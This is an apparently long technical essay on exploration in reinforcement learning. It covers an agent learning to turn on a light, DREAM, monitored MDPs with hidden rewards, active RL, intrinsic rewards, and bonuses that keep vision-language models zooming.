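In a dark room whose blocks stay in place for two episodes, the code would be either "blue is on the left" or "blue is on the right". The robot could learn to press the correct block from the code alone, with the light off. Flicking the switch would raise the decoder's probability for the true code from ½ to 1, giving a reward of $\log 2 - c$, where $\log 2$ is about 0.69. The robot would get this reward no matter how badly it pressed blocks at the time, so the value of looking would no longer depend on $u$.

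DREAM requires the identifying number, which the finished agent will not have. It also doesn't compare the penalty for looking with the benefit. Because rewards in the exploration episode do not count, a DREAM robot would turn on the light even if flicking the switch gave a reward of −9, a penalty at which the robot of the previous section would gain nothing from turning it on.

Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on small grid worlds and on one task with camera images. In the grid worlds, an agent had 20 steps to reach one of four goals, with a reward of −0.1 for each step and +1 for arriving. Four coloured buses led to the four goals, and their destinations changed from problem to problem. One version added useless grey buses as a distraction, and another added a map that showed all the destinations when the agent touched it.

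After a million steps of training, DREAM explored optimally in both versions. Two end-to-end methods, IMPORT and E-RL², scored no better than an agent that never explores. They ignored the buses and the map and walked to the goal. A third, VariBAD, took about three million steps to reach the same poor level. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty on information from DREAM, it wasted its exploration on the grey buses. In a cooking task, where the agent had to open fridges to learn what was in them, E-RL² scored 3.8 times lower than DREAM.

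The task with camera images is the closest to the dark room. A sign behind a barrier names a colour. Collecting the object of that colour gives +1, and collecting the wrong object gives −1. Only DREAM learned to walk round the barrier and read the sign. The end-to-end agents learned to avoid all the objects and scored about 0, like the robot that waits forever because red gives −100.

These experiments show that capable learning methods can fall into the trap, but not how common it is. Liu and colleagues designed the tasks so that exploring would differ from doing the task, and they averaged each result over only three training runs. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a learning algorithm's ordinary randomness is often enough for an agent to discover how to explore, and that researchers commonly add a bonus when it isn't.

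Later researchers also used separate objectives, and some found problems with DREAM. *Giving Feedback on Interactive Student Programs with Meta-Exploration* (2022) used DREAM's exploration reward to train an agent that finds bugs in students' programs by playing them. The correct grade replaces DREAM's encoding of the task, and because a grade contains only what the agent needs to find out, the penalty on information is unnecessary. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) trained separate exploration and task policies for a single task. *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relied mainly on DREAM because sophisticated exploration can be hard to learn end to end.

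*First-Explore, then Exploit* objects that DREAM has four hand-designed parts that interact in complex ways. It also suggests that DREAM may struggle if each training problem is itself hard to explore, since the agent may never learn what information the task requires. *MAMBA* (2024) tried DREAM on a task with three rooms, where it learned nothing useful and its total reward stayed negative. Four other methods earned total rewards above 100, including VariBAD, which DREAM had beaten in 2020. *MAMBA* acknowledges that poor settings may explain the failure, but the reversal suggests that separate objectives do not reliably solve the problem.

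### Can the robot learn what the switch does?

The robot has to learn what the switch does as well as what it is worth, and its sensors may limit how much it can find out. In *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains*, Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman (2021) study an agent that starts out knowing neither what its actions do nor what it can observe. In one of their examples, a switch in the left room controls a lamp in the right room. The agent can flip the switch or move to the other room, and it sees only whichever of the two objects is in its current room.

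After enough trials, the agent knows that turning the switch on and then walking next door leads to a lit room, but it can never know that the flip alone lit the lamp. The circuit might contain a movement detector, so that the lamp comes on only when the switch is on and the agent is in the room. Or the switch might work in reverse while the agent stands beside it, and walking next door might reverse it again. All these circuits produce the same observations whatever the agent does, and Bolander and colleagues note that preferring the simplest explanation would not single out the true one.

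An agent that only needs a lit room to work in doesn't need to know which of the circuits is present, because the plan "flip, then move" succeeds with any of them. The difference would matter if the agent had to save electricity while the room was empty.

Bolander and colleagues distinguish *explicit* knowledge, which the agent observes directly in the present state, from *implicit* knowledge, which it can also infer from its past actions and experience of the environment. (This sense of "implicit" is unrelated to the one in "implicit sub-goal".) In the two-room example, the agent has nothing further to infer. In another example, a box lights up from inside and becomes transparent when full, and is opaque when empty. An agent cannot see inside the opaque box, but if it has seen the full box glow and knows that a given state always looks the same, it can infer that the opaque box is empty.

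Suppose the dark-room robot turns on the light, sees blue on the left and turns the light off again. It loses its explicit knowledge of the colours but may still know them implicitly. It could never confirm by sight alone that the blocks keep their places in the dark, but it can infer this from the reward if pressing the remembered side in the dark gives +10 every time. The agents that Bolander and colleagues study have no reward to learn from.

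Their algorithm for learning explicit knowledge is guaranteed to work if the agent has observed every possible transition, without noise, in a deterministic world. In the dark room, flicking the switch a few times with each arrangement of the blocks would meet that condition, so the switch's effect is easy to learn. But a reward-driven beginner may stop flicking before it has seen enough. Even if it can predict exactly what the switch does, a learner that estimates values from its own results will still rate the flick at −1 until it has learned to press according to colour.

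In some tasks the agent can see everything except the rules. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark for language models, includes a game in which the agent must turn on every light in a network. It always sees which lights are on, but toggling one may also change others. The rules for this are hidden and differ between episodes, so the agent has to use some of its moves as experiments.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

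Hu and colleagues think reinforcement learning should be able to discover active perception in theory, but that in practice it needs too much experience to be used on robots, even when the agent can observe everything. Results are better in simulation, where experience is easy to collect.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025) tests three learning methods with memory, two based on recurrent networks and one on a transformer. In one task, RockSample, the agent must collect good rocks and leave bad ones, and it can test a rock with a sensor that grows less reliable with distance. In another, a version of the game Battleship, the agent observes only whether its last shot hit, so it must remember where it has already fired.

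All three methods beat agents without memory but fell short of agents that received more information. In Battleship, Tao and colleagues compared the agents with an optimal player that works from the same reports, so missing information does not explain the shortfall there. The agents also had to find their way through mazes while seeing only a patch of three squares by two in front of them. They learned two of the mazes, with 256 and 512 copies of the environment running in parallel. Tao and colleagues left the third out of the benchmark as an unsolved challenge, partly because its rare reward was hard to find by exploring.

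Most of these tasks test memory more than the choice to look, and scores on such tasks can be misleading even as measures of memory. In some simulated walking tasks from an older benchmark, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with partial information did better than memoryless agents with full information, so the type of network mattered more than what the agent could observe.

Looking is easier to learn when an agent doesn't have to build its own memory. *Simulating Human Audiovisual Search Behavior* (2026) trained an agent to locate a target by sight and sound, with a reward for accuracy and penalties for costly or inefficient actions. The agent received a ready-made belief about the target's location as input. It learned to turn when two locations seemed equally likely, to move forward when one object hid another, and to commit once a single location stood out. It got no reward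 for turning or moving, so these were implicit sub-goals that it found by trial and error.

Another kind of help is to train the agent directly to interpret what it senses. *Apple* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which the network receives the right answer after each guess, and reports that this works on several active-perception tasks. In the dark-room example, supervision raises $u$ without relying on the reward. Benchmarks can also reward looking sooner. In *Tactile MNIST* (2025), an agent explores objects by touch and has to make a prediction at every step, so a useful touch can improve its reward almost at once.

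Large multimodal models, which work with both images and text, already have extensive general training before they attempt such tasks. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on reading handwritten digits through a small movable window, without training them on the task. The window showed about a twelfth of a single-digit image at a time. A model could move it up to 36 times for one digit and 78 times for two, and its accuracy score did not depend on how many moves it used. The table gives the results for five of the models.

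| Model | One digit, whole image | One digit, by glimpses | Two digits, whole image | Two digits, by glimpses | Average steps, one digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98% | 75% | 97% | 47% | 8.2 |
| Claude-5-Fable | 95% | 50% | 89% | 16% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88% | 37% | 82% | 0% | 5.7 |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 94% | 23% | 90% | 0% | 16.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 91% | 13% | 92% | 0% | 2.8 |

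Gemini-3.7-Flash did best of the ten models. GLM-4.6V answered after fewer than three steps and scored little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Toh and colleagues also examined 1,600 attempts at the two-digit task in which the models kept written notes. In 323 of them the model named only one digit, and in 238 of those it had never seen any part of the other. These attempts used about 15 of the 78 available steps.

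Looking more did not solve the problem, however. Claude-5-Sonnet took the most steps in the table but still read fewer than a quarter of the single digits. Even when models had seen more than 75% of both digits, they named the pair correctly only 26% of the time. Toh and colleagues then pasted the glimpses a model had already collected into a single picture and asked the model again. Claude-5-Opus's accuracy on two digits rose from 13% to 67%.

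## When the agent cannot see its own reward

Suppose the robot is back in the lit room, where its score goes to a log file it cannot open. It knows that one colour of block always gives +10 and the other always gives −10, but not which is which. It can give up 1 point to have its score displayed when it presses a block.

If the robot never pays, it guesses in every episode, averages 0 and learns nothing. If it pays in its first episode, it knows the right colour from then on. Ignoring discounting, its expected total over $n$ episodes is

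$$-1 + 10(n - 1)$$

That is 9 points for two episodes and 989 for a hundred. Giving up a second point would teach the robot nothing new.

In the dark room, the robot has to turn on the light in every episode, because each coin toss makes what it saw last time useless. Turning on the light is therefore part of the best final policy. The display shows a fact that stays true, so the robot needs it only once. Seeing the score is a sub-goal of learning the task, but it is not part of the best final policy, because a robot that already knew the right colour would earn its 10 points without using the display.

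### Monitored MDPs

A *monitored* MDP models problems of this kind by adding a second process, the *monitor*, to an ordinary MDP. The monitor determines when the agent can see its reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the idea with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts one cell away from the small coin. It always receives the reward for a coin it collects, but it sees that reward only if it has first pushed a button, and it receives a penalty for pushing the button.

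| Piece | What it is | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The states, actions, transitions and rewards $r^E$ of an ordinary MDP | The agent's position, steps left and right, and the coins |
| Monitor states | The conditions the monitor can be in | On or off |
| Monitor actions | What the agent can do to the monitor | Push the button or leave it alone |
| Monitor reward $r^M$ | A reward or penalty for using the monitor | Negative while the monitor is on, 0 while it is off |
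| Monitor function | What the agent reads in place of $r^E$ | The true reward while the monitor is on, and ⊥ ("unobservable") while it is off |

The agent has to maximise the discounted sum of $r^E + r^M$, including the rewards it never sees, so ⊥ is different from a reward of zero. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who scores the agent's work and then leaves. The task stays the same, because the supervisor would give the same scores if present.

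The monitor has its own state, which can change depending on what the agent does in the environment. An agent may therefore have to walk to a button, carry a measuring device or find an expert before it can see a reward.

### Why an optimistic learner never pushes the button

Many learning algorithms explore by *optimism*. They start with high estimates for everything untried, choose the option with the highest estimate, and correct that estimate using the rewards they observe. A good option keeps its high estimate, but if the option is bad, its estimate falls and the agent tries something else.

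Suppose the corridor has six cells, the coins give rewards of 0.1 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. The small coin is one step away and the large one is four, so their discounted values from the start are about 0.10 and 0.96. An optimistic agent initially estimates both values at 1.

If the agent can see its rewards, it goes left first, because its estimate is 0.99 for the nearer coin and 0.96 for the farther one. It sees a reward of 0.1 and lowers its estimate. In the next episode it goes right, finds the large coin and has learned the best policy.

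With the monitor off, the agent also goes left first and receives 0.1, but it observes only ⊥. Nothing corrects its estimate, so it goes left again in every later episode. It also has no reason to push the button, because it already assigns both coins the highest possible value and expects the button to add only a penalty.

More frequent rewards do not necessarily help. Parisi and colleagues consider a version in which every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. The penalties shrink towards the right end, but an optimistic agent still takes the small coin because doing so ends the penalties sooner.

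The agent could replace each missing reward with a prediction from a *reward model* trained on the rewards it has seen. But if it never pushes the button, it never sees a coin's reward, so the model's prediction for the coins never changes.

### Active reinforcement learning

Researchers encountered this difficulty earlier in a simpler setting, where the agent can see any reward immediately by accepting a fixed penalty. Krueger, Evans and colleagues called this problem active reinforcement learning in a paper titled *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020, first presented at a workshop in 2016). *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial that compares two cheap treatments, where having doctors evaluate the outcome costs £5,000 per patient. If the treatments look almost equal after 200 patients, the trial's researchers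 must decide whether another evaluation is worth the money.

Krueger and colleagues begin with a *bandit* problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards. The best strategy is to accept the penalty for looking at the reward for a number of rounds, then stop looking for good. An agent that skips a look has the same information in the next round but fewer rounds in which to use what another look would reveal, so if looking was not worth the penalty before, it will not be worth it later.

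The problem is also harder when an agent must give up some reward each time it observes one. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the best arm from the start. Over $n$ rounds, the worst-case regret grows as $n^{1/2}$ in an ordinary bandit and as $n^{2/3}$ when each observation reduces the agent's reward. Over a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 10,000, up to constant factors. In an ordinary bandit, an agent loses little while telling two nearly equal arms apart, because the worse arm is almost as good. When observing reduces reward, the agent loses the same amount with each observation, however small the difference between the arms.

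In problems with several states, some rewards are not worth observing. For example, every game of chess starts from the same position whatever the policy, so that position's reward cannot affect which policy is best. The agent can also learn where its actions lead without observing any rewards, then use that knowledge to choose which rewards to observe.

Schulze and Evans explain why standard ways of exploring fail here:

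- Optimism treats the best plausible world as the real one. An agent that already knows its rewards has no reason to pay to see them.
- *Thompson sampling* draws one possible world at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were real, so it never pays either.
- Q-learning and similar methods compare the values of actions. Taking an action and paying to see its reward is always worth less than taking the same action without paying, so the agent learns not to look.

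Krueger and colleagues note that counting only the benefit of the next observation doesn't work either, because seeing one more reward rarely changes which arm seems best.

An agent that plans over its beliefs can in principle avoid these failures, since it can calculate how looking at a reward now would improve its later choices. Schulze and Evans adapted such a planner, BAMCP, which estimates the value of an action by simulating many possible futures, but it still looked far too rarely. It simulated the later steps of each future with a simple Q-learner trained on the rewards the agent had actually seen. Until the agent had seen some, this Q-learner chose badly, so looking led to no better choices in the simulations and the planner found no benefit in it. The dark-room beginner gives up the switch for the same reason, but here the problem arises in the planner's simulations.

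Their improved version, BAMCP++, lets the Q-learner keep learning inside each simulated future. It was tested on a bandit with two arms that gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time, where each look at the reward took 0.5 off the score. With more than about 15 rounds, it came close to the best possible score minus 1.5, the deduction for three looks. On 25 random problems with five states, it averaged 60.2 points, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that looked at the reward on the first few tries of every action. But on the largest problem, the simple rule scored 42.9 and BAMCP++ scored 32.9, because the planner had too few simulations to find good ways of exploring.

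Sometimes an agent should not look at its reward. Krueger and colleagues tested a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end and a penalty of 10 for each look, and an agent that never looked did remarkably well.

### Directed exploration-exploitation

The method that Parisi and colleagues propose for monitored MDPs does not try to calculate what a look is worth. It makes the agent try everything, including actions that seem bad. It counts the visits $N_t$ to every pair of state and action, where a state includes the condition of the monitor. "At the large coin with the monitor on" and "at the large coin with the monitor off" are therefore different states. At each step $t$, the agent does the following:

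1. It finds the pair it has visited least and makes that pair its goal.
2. It computes $\beta_t = \log t / N_t(\text{goal})$.
3. If $\beta_t$ is above a fixed threshold, it moves towards the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

In the corridor, the agent will eventually push the button and walk to the large coin with the monitor on, because those pairs would otherwise remain the least visited. Its estimates of the coins cannot prevent this because they do not affect its choice of goal. If several pairs tie for the lowest count, the agent picks the first in a fixed order, so that it does not change its goal on the way.

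To reach its goals, the agent learns a separate *successor function* for each pair $g$:

$$S_g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, \mathbb{1}\{(s_k,a_k) = g\}\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the agent is at the goal pair and 0 otherwise, so the sum is larger the sooner and more often the agent gets there. Q-learning can estimate this function with the indicator as the reward. The agent can always see this reward, because it knows where it is and what it has just done. DREAM, the method from the previous section, likewise trains exploration on a signal that does not depend on how well the agent does the task.

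Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent visits every pair without limit and yet spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. By step $t$, it has set out for any given pair fewer than $\log t/\bar\beta + 1$ times, where $\bar\beta$ is the threshold. If there are $M$ pairs and each trip takes at most $D$ steps on average, the expected share of time it has spent exploring is below

$$M D \cdot \frac{1 + (\log t)/\bar\beta}{t}$$

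The logarithm grows much more slowly than $t$, so this share tends to zero, and the agent's behaviour converges to the best policy.

The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and a way to get from any state-action pair to any other. Each reward must also be visible under some condition of the monitor. Finally, the monitor must be *truthful*, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing. If the display in the lit room swapped the scores of the two colours, the robot would learn to press red, and more exploration would strengthen the mistake.

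The experiments covered eight small environments, including grids of up to 36 cells and a corridor of 20. Each environment came in six versions. In one version, all rewards were visible. The other five used these monitors:

- a random monitor that hid half of the non-zero rewards;
- one that showed the current reward if the agent asked, for a penalty of 0.2;
- a button that turned the monitor on, for a penalty of 0.2 per step;
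- four experts, only one of whom was available at any step, with a penalty of 0.2 for consulting the right one;
- a monitor that showed rewards only after a correct sequence of actions, each with a penalty of 0.2.

Parisi and colleagues compared their method with five others, including optimism and a bonus for novelty, over 100 training runs each. When the agent could see all rewards and its actions had predictable results, optimism learned the best policy, as expected. But it settled on worse policies even with the random monitor. Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs across all environments and monitors. Its lead was not significant in River Swim, an environment where a current often pushes the agent back.

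These scores come from separate tests of the agent's learned policy, so they show that the method finds the best policy but leave out the points the agent lost in training. In the empty 36-cell room with the asking monitor, it saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps. It lost 0.2 points for each, or 1,500 in total, the value of 1,500 large coins. The agent was still exploring when training ended. With the threshold of 0.01 that Parisi and colleagues used, it could have begun to exploit at step 40,000 only if it had visited every pair at least about 1,060 times.

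*Reward-free* exploration avoids this question by separating the two phases completely. In the setting of *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026), the learner sees no reward while it explores and is given the true reward afterwards. An agent in a monitored MDP is not given the rewards afterwards, so it must find each one itself.

### Rewards that the agent can never see

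Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does, for example because the sensors cover only part of a building. The problem can then be *unsolvable*, meaning that the agent cannot learn which policy is best however much it explores. Kazemipour and colleagues propose that the agent assume every reward it cannot see is the lowest possible, and choose the best policy on that assumption. They call this policy *minimax-optimal* because it does as well as possible in the worst case.

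In their illustration, an agent can move up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach an outcome it can never observe. The left path may lead to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold. A cautious agent takes the gold. It may have missed the chest, but it had no way to find out.

The difficulty is that an agent shouldn't give up on a reward just because it has not seen it yet. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues, Monitored MBIE-EB, learns a model of both the environment and the monitor and alternates between two types of episode. In *optimize* episodes, it assumes the lowest reward wherever it has never seen one. In *observe* episodes, it sets out to see rewards it has not seen before. After $n$ failed attempts to see a reward, it estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed at no more than

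$$1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

where $\beta$ here is a constant that sets how sure the agent wants to be. With $\beta = 3$, the estimate is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually loses interest in rewards that never appear.

For this algorithm, Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first limit on how long learning takes in a monitored MDP. With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent's policy falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the minimax-optimal one is at most of the order of

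$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\,\rho}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the longest an episode can last, and $\rho$ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that the agent can see at all. If a monitor shows a reward only 5% of the time, the limit is 20 times higher than for a perfectly reliable one. Kazemipour and colleagues also show, for a simpler bandit problem, that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence on $\rho$.

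Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid in which certain cells always gave a reward of −10 that the agent could never see. The agent learned to avoid them. With the method of Parisi and colleagues, it kept walking into them, because that method had filled in the missing rewards with random guesses that nothing ever corrected. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that starting from low guesses would have fixed this in the long run. The new algorithm did significantly better on 43 of the 48 earlier benchmarks and about equally well on the other five, although they adjusted its settings by hand for each environment. When they gave the agent a correct model of an unreliable monitor in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps.

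### Generalising from seen rewards to unseen ones

Assuming the worst can be wasteful when the unseen cases resemble the seen ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use the example of a robot that waters house plants, which need water when dry even if the owners are away and cannot approve the watering.

Their simulated robot moves around a room of 100 cells with eight plants. It earns +1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The room has more than $10^{18}$ possible states, too many to list, so the reward model is a neural network that estimates rewards for states it has never encountered.

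In one experiment, the robot could ask to see its reward at any step, for a penalty of 0.2. With the reward model, it soon learned to water the plants properly and stopped asking. A robot that counted missing rewards as zero kept asking at every step, and one that ignored steps with missing rewards asked whenever it watered a plant. Both still incurred the penalty after they should have stopped needing to see the reward.

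In another experiment, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room, but it learned to water the plants in both halves about equally well. Formally, this problem is unsolvable, because the robot's observations cannot rule out that watering on the right is harmful. A robot that assumed the worst about every reward it couldn't see would have stayed out of the right half and not watered the plants there.

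Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put four cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus gave a reward of −1, which the robot could not see. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though the two looked different to its sensors. It had no evidence that water could harm any plant.

A more cautious way to train the robot uses 500 reward models, each trained from a different random starting point. Their predictions are similar for familiar plants but may differ for unfamiliar ones. The method repeatedly draws ten of the models and improves the policy according to the five that score it lowest, or only the single lowest. Without this caution, the robot watered one unfamiliar type of plant 4.0 times per episode, almost as often as the familiar plants in the same half, though the number varied widely between runs. Both cautious policies watered the unfamiliar type about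 a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants 16% to 30% more often.

In that test, however, cacti also grew in the left half, so the robot had already seen that watering some plants was a mistake. The experiment doesn't show that caution would have saved the cacti if all the visible plants had needed water. If all 500 models have learned only that plants need water, they may all make the same mistake.

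### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy begins a more abstract theory by asking which unseen rewards an agent can learn about at all. The theory covers agents that value something they do not directly perceive. One example is a donor who pays to prevent malaria in a distant country. The donor usually never sees the result, but someone could go and check.

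The robot could not learn which block to choose if the lit room had no display, no file and no other sign of which colour gave +10. The two possible worlds would look identical to the robot but require opposite policies. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given what the robot knows, would hide the problem without solving it. Either block would then count as 0, and the robot would appear to have no regret, although an agent that knew the right colour would score 10 points per episode.

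Kosoy therefore defines the reward in terms of what the agent could observe. An *instrumental state* consists of the probabilities of everything the agent might see in future, for every way it might act. Two situations that the agent could not tell apart by any experiment have the same instrumental state. An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each instrumental state. The function must be continuous, and the reward for a random mixture of states must be the average of their rewards, because the agent could not distinguish the mixture from a lottery between them by any experiment.

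Kosoy proves that this definition is equivalent to one based on experiments. Every instrumental reward function has an experiment that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward of the state in which it began. Running the experiment may reduce the reward the agent collects, and it may destroy what it measures. In Kosoy's example, an agent that wants paperclips pulls levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal, but also makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the shape. The agent should open the shutter occasionally while it learns and otherwise keep it closed, much as the corridor agent should eventually leave the button alone. The setting of Krueger and colleagues, in which each look at the reward carries a fixed penalty, is a special case.

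Kosoy also proves an upper bound on regret for agents that can see the state of the world but may not know what it means for the reward. For example, a robot sorting gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold but has to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier. As the agent becomes more patient, the leading term of the bound depends on how varied the possible reward functions are, how long an experiment takes on average and how much the agent's starting point can affect its long-run reward. The variety of ways the world might respond to the agent's actions affects only a smaller term, though Kosoy warns that this term may still be large in practice.

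The result also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, so it does not cover experiments that could destroy the agent. Kosoy discusses a robot bodyguard that may have to block a bullet with its body to protect someone. Whether this was worth doing depends on what happens to the person afterwards, which the destroyed robot cannot observe. If all outcomes after its destruction look the same to the robot, an instrumental reward function must give them the same value, whether or not the person survived.

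## Rewarding the learner for looking

A beginner in the dark room gives up the switch because flicking it and then pressing at random averages −1, while guessing in the dark averages 0. The most direct remedy is to give the robot a bonus for the flick while it is learning. With a bonus of $b$, using the switch is worth

$$18u - 10 + b$$

where $u$ is again the probability that the robot presses the blue block in a lit room. For a beginner, any bonus above 1 makes the switch the better choice. The robot then gets practice in the light, and once $u$ passes 5/9 the task reward alone gives it a reason to flick the switch, so the bonus can stop. Researchers call a bonus of this kind, for novelty, surprise or looking, an *intrinsic reward*. The difficulty lies in choosing what should earn it and when it should end.

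### The playroom

In the playroom that Singh and colleagues built in 2004, a simulated agent has an eye, a hand and a movable marker. The room contains a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks and a toy monkey. The agent can use an object only when its eye and hand are both on it. Pressing the blue block turns music on and pressing the red one turns it off, but both look grey unless the light is on. A kicked ball rolls to the marker. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the music is playing and the room is dark. Making it cry out takes the agent 14 steps.

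| Steps | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Moves its eye to the switch, moves its hand to its eye, pushes the switch | The light comes on |
| 4–6 | Finds the blue block with its eye, moves its hand there, presses the block | The music starts |
| 7–9 | Finds the switch again, moves its hand there, presses the switch | The light goes off |
| 10–14 | Finds the bell, puts the marker on it, finds the ball, moves its hand there, kicks the ball | The bell rings and the monkey cries |

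The agent needs the light at step 4 and has to turn it off at step 9, so a lasting reward for a lit room would discourage it from finishing. (The light is a less strict requirement here than in the dark room. Pressing the red block only turns the music off, so an agent that could press grey blocks might simply try both until it heard music.)

The agent learns these steps as *options*, reusable subroutines that designers usually have to define in advance. Here the designers only specified that changes in light and sound were worth noticing, and they called these changes *salient events*. The first time a salient event happens, perhaps because the agent has hit the switch by accident, the agent creates an option for bringing it about. It also learns a model that predicts where the option will end.

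One option can use another as a single step, so an option for starting the music can begin with the option for turning on the light. The agent also learns several options at once. If an action taken for one purpose is also consistent with another option, the agent uses the result to improve that option too.

Each salient event earns the agent an intrinsic reward of

$$r^i = \tau\,[1 - P(s' \mid s)]$$

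where $s$ is the state before the event and $s'$ the state after it. $P$ is the probability that the option's model gave to that outcome, and $\tau$ (tau) is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. At first the model is poor, $P$ is near 0 and the agent earns nearly the full $\tau$. The agent therefore repeats the event, which improves both its policy and its model. As $P$ approaches 1 the bonus disappears, and the agent gets "bored", as Singh and colleagues put it, and tries something else. If it later causes the same event from an unfamiliar state, the model is wrong again and the bonus returns.

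The bonus affects only the agent's choice of what to do next. It isn't included in the values inside the options, so the agent can stop seeking the light without forgetting how to turn it on.

Early in the experiment, the agent learned to turn the light on and off, and it did so many times before the bonus faded. It learned to produce the harder events later but quickly, because it already had the options they required. Once the bonus had gone, it still used the light switch, but only as a step towards the music and the monkey.

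Singh and colleagues then compared two agents that received a task reward only when the monkey cried, one with the intrinsic reward and one without. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the agent with the intrinsic reward took clearly fewer steps between one cry and the next.

However, this agent's designers had decided in advance that changes in light were interesting, which pointed the agent towards the switch. They meant the list of salient events to suit many tasks, but a necessary step that changed neither light nor sound would have earned no bonus. They also acknowledged that unexpected events explain only part of what makes exploration interesting.

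### A bonus that ends too soon

The playroom bonus stops when the agent can predict the event, which may be long before the agent can make use of it. Suppose the dark-room robot receives this bonus with $\tau = 3$, and each flick removes a tenth of the remaining error in its prediction. The first flick earns a bonus of 3, the eleventh about 1.05 and the twelfth about 0.94. From the twelfth flick on, the bonus is smaller than the one point that a beginner loses on average by using the switch. If the robot still presses at random after eleven flicks, it will start to avoid the switch again.

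In the playroom, the light led to further salient events, such as the start of the music, and each had its own bonus. In the dark room, however, the press ends the episode. A bonus for surprise therefore works best when the first step leads to further surprises.

### Models that stop zooming

Current vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can face a similar problem. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025) points out that software may shrink a large image before the model receives it, which blurs small text and other details. A model with a zoom tool can choose a region and get an enlarged crop of it. If the model is rewarded only for correct answers, zooming is an implicit sub-goal for any question about a detail it can't otherwise make out.

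In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) let Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, zoom into images and select frames from videos. Before any training with these operations, the model used them in about 20% of its attempts. It answered correctly in 23.2% of those attempts, compared with 49.5% of the attempts that relied on text alone. In many of the failures, the operation itself produced an error.

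A strong model can also perform worse when it has to look in a new way. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) reports that a model with 235 billion parameters averaged 88.9% when given full-resolution images, but only 79.9% when it had to request the crops through a tool.

Su and colleagues call the result a "learning trap". The model gets more negative feedback when it zooms, and many training questions don't require zooming, so it abandons the operations before it has learned to use them. This trap is harder to escape than the one in the dark room, where guessing never averages more than 0, because a vision-language model can answer many questions correctly and keep improving without zooming.

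Training on demonstrations did not keep the model using visual operations. Su and colleagues first trained it on 7,500 worked examples, most of them made with the help of GPT-4o. Some contained a deliberately wrong crop followed by the right one, to teach the model to correct itself. After this *warm start*, the model used visual operations in about 55% of its answers. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one then reduced that share to zero within 240 training steps.

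The remedy was to change the reward to

$$r' = r + \alpha \max(H - \rho,\, 0)\, z + \beta \min(N - n,\, 0)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for correctness, $z$ is 1 if the answer used a visual operation and 0 if it didn't, and $n is the number of operations in the answer$. For each question, $\rho$ (rho) is the share of the model's answers that used a visual operation. The first added term is a bonus the model receives only while $\rho$ is below the target $H$. The second is a penalty for each operation beyond the limit $N$. Su and colleagues set $H$ to 0.3, $N$ to 1, $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.05.

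The model answered every training question eight times. If only one of the eight answers used an operation, that answer received a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125), or about 0.09. If two did, each received 0.025, and if three or more did, none received a bonus. A second zoom within one answer subtracted 0.05.

The bonus and the penalty are small compared with the 1 point for a correct answer, but they can still matter. The learning algorithm, *GRPO*, scores each answer by comparing it with the others to the same question, and rescales the differences within the group. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, only the bonus and the penalty distinguish them.

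With the new reward, the model's use of visual operations fell for about 50 training steps and then stayed level for roughly 150. During that time zooming was less accurate than text alone, and the bonus kept the model practising. After about 200 steps its use of the operations began to rise, eventually reaching about 80%. Since the bonus stops at 30%, it can't account for most of that rise. The model had become good enough at zooming that the reward for correct answers could sustain its use.

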